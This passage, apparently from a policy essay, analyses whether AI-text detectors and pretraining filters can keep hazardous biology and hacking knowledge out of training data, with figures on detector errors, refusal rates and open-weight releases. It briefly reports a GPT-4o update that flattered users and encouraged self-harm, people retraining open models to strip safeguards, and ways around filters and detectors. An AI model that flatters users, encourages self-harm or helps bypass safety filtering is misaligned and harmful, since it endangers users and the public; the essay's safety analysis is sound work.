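In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) tested open detectors on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019, before language models could write much convincing text. Binoculars flagged about 15% to 25% of the comments, depending on the group, and another detector, RADAR, flagged 40% to 73%. Binoculars' developers had claimed a false-positive rate of 0.01%, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Who wrote that?* In every group, Binoculars flagged a slightly smaller share of comments from 2024, after chatbots had become common, so its flags were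 almost no help in estimating how much of the text models had written.

The comments were often short, which makes detection harder, and the audit left out commercial detectors. It also found that Binoculars wrongly flagged 21% of 2019 Reddit comments from a forum for Black users, compared with about 15% from two political forums. A developer who deleted everything such a detector flagged would remove more of some people's writing than of others'.

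The researchers then retrained one detector on old comments it had wrongly flagged. Its false-positive rate on YouTube comments fell from 14–17% to 9–15%, depending on the news channel. Corpus builders could do the same with their own old snapshots, although this improvement was modest.

Tufts, Zhao and Li, in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, found that seven detectors did poorly on unfamiliar subjects and on text from unfamiliar models, and that people who make a moderate effort can evade them.

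### Text that a person and a model write together

Many people write with a model instead of publishing its answer unchanged, so developers have to decide how much help makes a page model-written. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write short texts in an editor that recorded whether the person or a model wrote each word. They kept 362 texts after removing those with signs of outside copying, and most were co-written. Models wrote about half the words, and authorship switched between person and model about 23 times per text.

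The researchers called a text model-written if a model had produced at least half of it. By that definition, Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5% of the human texts and GPTZero 11.5%. Those rates are much higher than Epoch AI's, partly because a "human" text could be almost half model-written and a "mixed" verdict counted as a flag. Seven of the eight open detectors flagged at least 95% of the human texts, so a developer who used them would have to discard nearly everything.

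For hazardous knowledge, the source of the facts matters more than the exact share of the text that a model wrote. If a scientist supplied every fact in a paper and a model only corrected the grammar, deleting the paper would remove harmless research with no safety benefit. A detector that judges whole pages might also keep an article written mostly by a person, even if that person pasted in a paragraph of hazardous detail from a chatbot.

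### What would happen if a developer deleted every flagged page?

The 32.8% estimate for August 2026 implies that, of 1,000 English pages from that month, models wrote or edited 328 and people wrote the other 672 unaided. If Open Pangram has a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, it correctly flags 236 of the 328 and wrongly flags 30 of the 672. A developer who deletes all 266 flagged pages keeps 734, of which 92 (12.5%) are written or edited by models.

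The table repeats the calculation for other error rates. The second row uses the sensitivity that Visokay and colleagues' full statistical model implies for recent English pages.

| Pages and detector | Model-written before | Sensitivity | Human pages lost | Model-written after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, Open Pangram | 32.8% | 72% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| English only, Open Pangram, higher sensitivity | 32.8% | 93% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
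| English only, Pangram 4 | 32.8% | 87% | 0.01% | 6% |
| English and another language, Open Pangram | 20.2% | 72% | 28.5% | 9% |

In the last row, the developer loses more than a quarter of the human-written pages to remove less than three-quarters of the model-written ones. For pages with no English, a detector with 36% sensitivity would reduce the model-written share only from 17% to about 11.5%, even if it never flagged a human-written page.

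These results are approximate because the first, third and fourth rows use sensitivities measured on text written entirely by models, while the estimates of model-written pages also include pages that a model only edited.

### Why authorship is a poor guide to hazard

Even a perfect detector would not identify hazardous pages. It would flag a model-written hotel description and pass a hazardous paper that a scientist wrote in 2015.

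Dycke and colleagues studied a similar problem in student essays. They tested whether detectors could flag only the model-written sentences that broke a rule by supplying a main idea or answering the assignment directly. The F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of one detector, Pangram, fell from 0.85 for finding any model-written sentence to 0.44 for finding the ones that broke the rule. The detectors respond to surface features of the wording, which don't show whether a sentence contains an important idea. A detector would have the same difficulty telling a dangerous model-written sentence from a harmless one.

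How much it helps to delete model-written pages depends on what share of the leaked hazardous pages they make up. In the earlier illustration, they added 8% to the leak from human-written pages, so they were about 7% of the total. Deleting them with a perfect detector would remove that 7% and leave the roughly 93% that people wrote. It would also delete about a quarter of all the pages in the snapshot.

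If models wrote a third of the hazardous pages, model-written text would account for about 57% of the leak under the same assumptions, and a perfect detector would more than halve the leak. A detector with a sensitivity of 72% would reduce it by about 41%. A developer who doesn't know what share of the hazardous pages models wrote can't tell whether deletion would be worth the lost text.

### Three narrower uses

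A developer could instead apply a stricter hazard threshold to pages that the detector flags. It could use O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter, which relies on the blocklist alone, on flagged pages and their two-stage filter on the rest. In the English example, the detector flags 26.6% of pages. If the blocklist terms are equally common in flagged and unflagged pages, this combination deletes about 2.9% of all pages, compared with 8.4% if the strong filter is used on every page and 0.9% if the two-stage filter is.

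If the blocklist misses 2.6% of rewritten hazardous pages and the classifier wrongly keeps 10% of the rest, the two-stage filter would miss about 12% of hazardous model-written pages, and the combined rule about 5%. Mistaken flags would also remove fewer than 0.4% of human pages instead of 4.5%, because the stricter rule deletes a flagged page only if it also contains the blocklist terms.

This is the most promising of the three uses, partly because the detector has to score only the pages that the blocklist catches. Open Pangram processed about 30 pages a second for Visokay and colleagues. At that speed, scoring all 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus would take about 158 days, but scoring only the 34 million with blocklist terms would take about 13. However, the rule can't catch a plain-language explanation that contains too few blocklist terms.

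Detectors could also help specialists choose which pages to read. Reviewers can check only a tiny part of a corpus, and they may want to see how hazardous subjects appear in model-written text. In the English example, 89% of the pages that Open Pangram flags are model-written, compared with 33% of a random sample. But if models wrote only 6% of technical pages, about half of the flagged ones would be human-written. A commercial detector with few false positives would work better here, and its cost would matter less for a few thousand pages.

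The third use is to estimate the hazard filter's miss rate on model-written text that people have posted, which would show whether the filter needs retraining. Specialists would label a set of hazardous pages, or pages on a harmless stand-in subject, without seeing the filter's decisions. The developer would then compare the filter's miss rate on pages the detector flags with its miss rate on pages from before chatbots.

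Detector errors would make the difference in miss rates look smaller. Suppose the filter misses 2% of human-written pages and 5% of model-written ones. Its miss rate on the pages the detector flags would be about 4.7% if 89% of them are model-written, but only 3.5% if half are. The developer can correct for this if it can estimate both the filter's miss rate on human-written text and the detector's false-positive rate from the old pages. A harder problem is that detectors may miss model-written text in a polished scientific style, which the hazard filter may handle differently from the model-written text they catch.

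### What if a developer uses only old snapshots?

A date cut-off needs no detector. Of the 71 snapshots that Visokay and colleagues studied, 35 came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and models had written very little of the text in them. The date of a snapshot is more reliable than the date on a page, because Common Crawl records when it saved the page and most pages carry no publication date.

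A cut-off has few of the errors that affect detectors. It works equally well in every language, doesn't penalise any writing style, and can't become outdated as new models appear. Detectors need regular checks because companies can update them without notice and the models that generate the text keep changing, so Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits.

By October 2026, though, a model trained only on such snapshots would lack almost four years of news, laws, software and research. Programmers would notice quickly, since it would not know about recent versions of their tools. The developer would also lose all the human-written pages published after the snapshots, and in August 2026 people still wrote roughly two-thirds of English pages without a model's help.

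Some of the human-written pages that the cut-off excludes, such as new papers, are also hazardous, so the cut-off gives the developer a little protection that a detector would not. It does not remove hazardous pages from before 2022. O'Brien and colleagues' corpus came from that period and probably still contained tens of thousands of pages on the target subject after filtering.

A developer could restore some current knowledge by letting the finished model search the web. But O'Brien and colleagues' models were able to use facts in a prompt, so a search tool could give a filtered model access to the pages that the developer had removed from its training data. The developer would need to filter the search results as well.

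A better compromise may be to take most of the corpus from old snapshots and add a small amount of recent text. If 10% of the pages came from the August 2026 snapshot, about 2.4% of the corpus would be model-written or model-edited. The developer could then run the more expensive detector on the recent pages and apply the stricter hazard threshold to those it flagged.

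## Why does one developer's filter depend on what others release?

A developer controls its own training data, but not what knowledge other companies' models contain, which requests they refuse or whether anyone can download them. Those choices help determine how much hazardous model-written text later web crawls collect. They also affect how much protection a filter gives, since a person who cannot get hazardous information from a filtered model can ask an unfiltered one.

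### How much does each source model add?

The number of hazardous pages that one source model adds to the open web in a year is roughly

pages = hazardous requests × share answered × share of answers with real hazardous knowledge × share published.

The total number of AI-written pages containing hazardous knowledge depends on every model in use. A hazard filter reduces how many of those pages get into one developer's corpus. It reduces the total only by whatever that developer's own model would have added.

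Models differ widely in how often they refuse. Beam's developers tested 13 open-weight models on BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that includes 398 biology requests a model should refuse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

If all 13 models received the same number of such requests and people published the same share of the answers, the ten models that refused least would have written at least 87% of the published answers. If one of those ten started refusing as often as Muse Glimmer, the number of published answers would fall by only about 6%. Real use is far less even, so a single popular model with weak refusals could account for more of these answers than the other 12 together. BioTIER counts any substantive answer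 as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong, so these rates overstate how much hazardous knowledge the models would write down.

Closed models, which run only on their operators' servers, also add to the total. The ChatGPT, Grok and Claude conversations that turned up in search results all came from services that their developers run. The strongest closed models probably contain more rare facts than open ones, and many people use them. But an operator can make a closed model's refusals stricter for every user on the same day.

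One model's refusals might limit the hazardous knowledge another model learns. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its open-weight model Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 is much weaker at hacking than its general ability would predict. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would contain little on the subject. The allegation is unproven and the explanation is a guess, but by the same reasoning, web pages written by a model that reliably refuses hazardous requests should carry less hazardous knowledge into other developers' training data.

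### Why can't a developer take a release back?

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The same paper reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. An open model's refusal rate on release day is therefore closer to its lifetime maximum than to its lifetime average.

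Published pages also last. Suppose unfiltered models add 1,000 hazardous pages a year for three years, and then every developer starts filtering. If use of the unfiltered models already downloaded halves each year, they add 500 pages in the next year, then 250, then 125, and so on, which eventually brings the total to about 4,000. That number falls only as sites close or delete pages, and old snapshots of the web still contain the deleted ones.

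### Which open-weight developers say that they filter?

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and others examined the documents for ten widely used open-weight model families. From the organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads and chose each one's most downloaded model as of October 2025.

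| Model family | What its documents say about selecting training data for safety |
|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | A dedicated section |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia), Phi-4 (Microsoft) | A paragraph |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) | One to three sentences |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), GLM-4.5 (Z.ai), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML) | Nothing |

Six of the ten therefore say something, but some of them describe safety work in later stages of training, not a filter on pretraining data. The other four may still have filtered their pretraining data without saying so.

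Newer documents are not much more informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out certain personal information and other sensitive data to protect privacy. Beam's filter targeted similar data.

Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had removed hacking-related data while training Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by November 4. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

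Moonshot's case also shows that hazardous material can enter at several points. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking content had entered the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and the practice tasks it used later. It removed the material from both. The original pretraining corpus may remain unfiltered, which would help explain why the score fell by less than ten points.

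Some developers of biological models give more detail. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers state which data they excluded.

Vague model cards are a further problem for anyone who trains on another model's text. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the cards' safety sections rely on general disclaimers, and that a model's developer predicts what these sections contain better than the model's popularity does. It adds that users can't tell which other models contributed to a model's training data, or what those models may have passed on.

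### Would two developers both choose to filter?

In an invented example, two developers release similar models. If both filter their training data, the world gains 10 units of benefit. If only one does, the benefit is 3 units rather than 5, because people looking for hazardous knowledge turn to the unfiltered model and some of that model's text gets past the other developer's filter. Each developer receives half of the total benefit but pays for its own filter.

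| Who filters | Total benefit | Results for A and B if a filter costs 4 | Results for A and B if a filter costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Only A | 3 | −2.5 and 1.5 | −1.5 and 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When a filter reduces its developer's payoff by 4, developer A does better without one whether or not developer B filters. If B filters, A gets 1.5 by not filtering and 1 by filtering. If B doesn't, A gets 0 by not filtering and −2.5 by filtering. B faces the same choice, so neither filters, although both would be better off if both did.

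When a filter costs 3, developer A should filter if developer B does, and not otherwise. If B filters, A gets 2 by filtering and 1.5 by not filtering. Each developer would filter without a subsidy or a law if it had good reason to believe that the other was really filtering, but the vague statements in today's model documents don't provide that reason.

A private gain from filtering, such as a better reputation or fewer lawsuits, works like a lower cost. At a cost of 4, a private gain of more than 2.5 would make filtering worthwhile for A even if B never filtered.

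Biology may be close to the case where filtering has smaller drawbacks. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built needed little computation and reduced general ability only slightly, and they concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. Removing hacking knowledge seems to have larger drawbacks, because customers pay for coding ability and defenders need to understand attacks. Moonshot accepted some of those drawbacks anyway, so the incentives can't be as bad for every company as the first version of the example implies.

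Developers' choices also depend on one another when they decide what to release. Beam's developers judged whether to release it by marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of comparable open-weight models. They rated its biological risk "Limited" partly because comparable capability was already widely available. Moonshot makes a similar comparison when it says it does not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

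This standard makes sense for a single release, since removing knowledge that everyone can get elsewhere does little good. But if every developer applies it, the least careful one sets the baseline. Each release then makes the next one look less risky, and no developer has much reason to be the first to filter.

### What does a filtered model still protect against?

Anyone who wants hazardous knowledge can download a model whose developer didn't filter its training data. This is a serious objection to filtering. It is also a reason not to overrate the leak through model-written text, because someone with an unfiltered model doesn't need a filtered one to relearn the same facts from the web.

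How much the filter helps depends partly on how many people switch to another model. Suppose 100 people ask a filtered model for something dangerous and all of them fail. If half give up, the filter has stopped 50 people, but if 95 succeed with another model, it has stopped only five. The people most likely to give up are probably the least determined, and so also the least likely to carry out an attack.

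Some evidence comes from image generators, although sexual images are a very different subject from hazardous knowledge. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) links filtering in Stable Diffusion 2, an open image model, to a substantial drop in its use for sexual content. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the earlier Stable Diffusion 1, whose documentation mentions no safety filtering, among the models commonly used for deepfakes, so filtering the newer version did not take the older one out of use.

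A developer's filter protects more when the filtered model is much stronger than the unfiltered alternatives. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the gap at 6 to 12 months. If hazardous knowledge increases with general ability, a closed developer's filter or refusals would delay public access to its newest model's extra hazardous knowledge by a few months, or longer if open developers filter too.

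The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies placed K3 significantly below the newest models with strong hacking skills in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never gained full control on 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

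However, the gap is smaller for ordinary users than in those tests, because the testers switched off the safeguards on the American closed models, which the public can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. A person may therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

Someone can also get facts from a weaker unfiltered model and paste them into a prompt for a stronger filtered one, since filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts it is given. A filter on the stronger model therefore protects less than the difference in ability between the two suggests.

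Beam's developers ran a small trial of how much direct access to a current model helps novices. They asked 20 people without scientific training to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Participants had five hours, no laboratory and no source except their assigned model, and an expert graded the plans. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one K3 user accounted for about 85% of that group's total. The trial was too small to show that either model is safe, but it suggests that most novices would get little help from five hours with a current open model, so a filter would have made little difference for them. Filtering may matter more for people with some training, and for later models.

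A leak through model-written text would matter most if nearly every strong model were filtered. Unfiltered models would then be old and weak, so someone seeking hazardous knowledge from a strong model would have to attack a filtered one. As long as strong unfiltered models are easy to download, the leak adds little to what a determined person can already get.

### Do openness and free speech count against filtering?

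Supporters of open-weight models point out that outside researchers can inspect them, that small organisations can run them cheaply, and that they stop a few companies from controlling the technology. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Moonshot argues that open models also help organisations find flaws in their own software. None of these benefits requires a model to know how to make a weapon. The lab that trained the Deep Ignorance models has long released open models itself, and O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as a way to keep powerful models open.

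The argument from public availability is harder to answer. If a fact is already in textbooks, deleting it from one corpus mostly inconveniences students. But a model can also explain the fact, connect it to others and, unlike a textbook, answer follow-up questions. The argument is strong for well-known biology but weak for knowledge that only a few specialists could assemble.

The worry that safety filters could also serve censors has some basis in practice. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* reports that Chinese companies use keyword lists to remove politically "problematic" text from their training data, much as hazard filters use them to remove dangerous text. It also cites studies in which Western models censored themselves when prompted in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had shaped so much of the text available in it.

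Those studies are also among the clearest real examples of this dependence. One actor changed public text, and other developers' models absorbed the result, though no one intended this. The comparison is imperfect because a government was removing and promoting views on a huge scale, whereas chatbot users would be adding scattered technical facts.

The paper does not call for researchers to stop, and it includes replies to its own argument, for instance that governments that want censorship can simply ban foreign models and that courts in democracies limit what officials can demand. Filtering pretraining data is also hard to misuse, because it requires access to the whole training process and the money to retrain a model. On balance, the objection justifies keeping the removed categories narrow and public, but not leaving weapons knowledge in the data.

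One of its remedies is to have many competing models, so that no company or state controls what people can learn. This does conflict with filtering, because with more independent developers, it is more likely that at least one releases a strong model without a filter.

### What could developers and governments do together?

A shared filter would lower each developer's costs, which is enough to change the outcome in the two-developer example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related pretraining data as a priority. One expert group could build and update the filter, test it on recent model-written text, and spare small developers the expense of assembling sensitive documents. The group would have to keep its sensitive test documents and its list of removed pages private.

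Since a person needs only one model that has the knowledge, a shared filter protects better than separate filters if its miss rate is no higher, even though it would have the same gaps everywhere. Suppose ten developers each use a separate filter with an independent 5% chance of missing a given page. The page gets into at least one of their corpora 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With one shared filter that has the same miss rate, it gets into all ten corpora 5% of the time and into none the other 95%. However, a shared filter would give whoever runs it a lot of power over what models know, so the censorship objection applies to it more strongly than to ten separate filters.

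Disclosure would help developers who are willing to filter if others do. A useful statement would give the categories removed, the share of documents deleted in each, the miss rate on old and model-written test documents, and the training stages the filter covered. An attacker would learn little from these numbers. Companies have other reasons to keep them private, including competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

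Outsiders would also need a way to check the statements. Cryptographers are developing proofs that a developer excluded certain data, but these still require far too much computation to use on a large model. For now, independent auditors with access to a sample of the corpus are the more realistic option.

Chatbot companies and website owners can reduce the supply of pages containing hazardous AI-written text. They could keep shared conversations out of crawls unless the user chooses otherwise, and remove hazardous ones that people report. Model-hosting sites could refuse versions that people have retrained to comply with dangerous requests. *Video Deepfake Abuse* finds that such modified versions, rather than the original models, account for much of the misuse of open image and video generators. Moderation doesn't affect copies already made, and it helps only on sites that take part.

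Legal duties could reach developers who won't act voluntarily. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* notes, and lawmakers could require disclosure to independent auditors too. Disclosure alone wouldn't require developers to delete hazardous pages, but regulators would at least learn who filters.

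China has gone further in controlling content. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models' output to reflect "socialist core values", so companies filter their training data. This shows that a law can change the data used by a whole national industry, and that the forbidden content can easily be political. China has since proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware, but these were still a draft open for comment in October 2026.

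A legal duty to filter would work best if the countries with the leading open-weight developers adopted it together. If only one did, its developers would bear the cost of filtering while people elsewhere kept downloading and using unfiltered models and publishing the text they produce.
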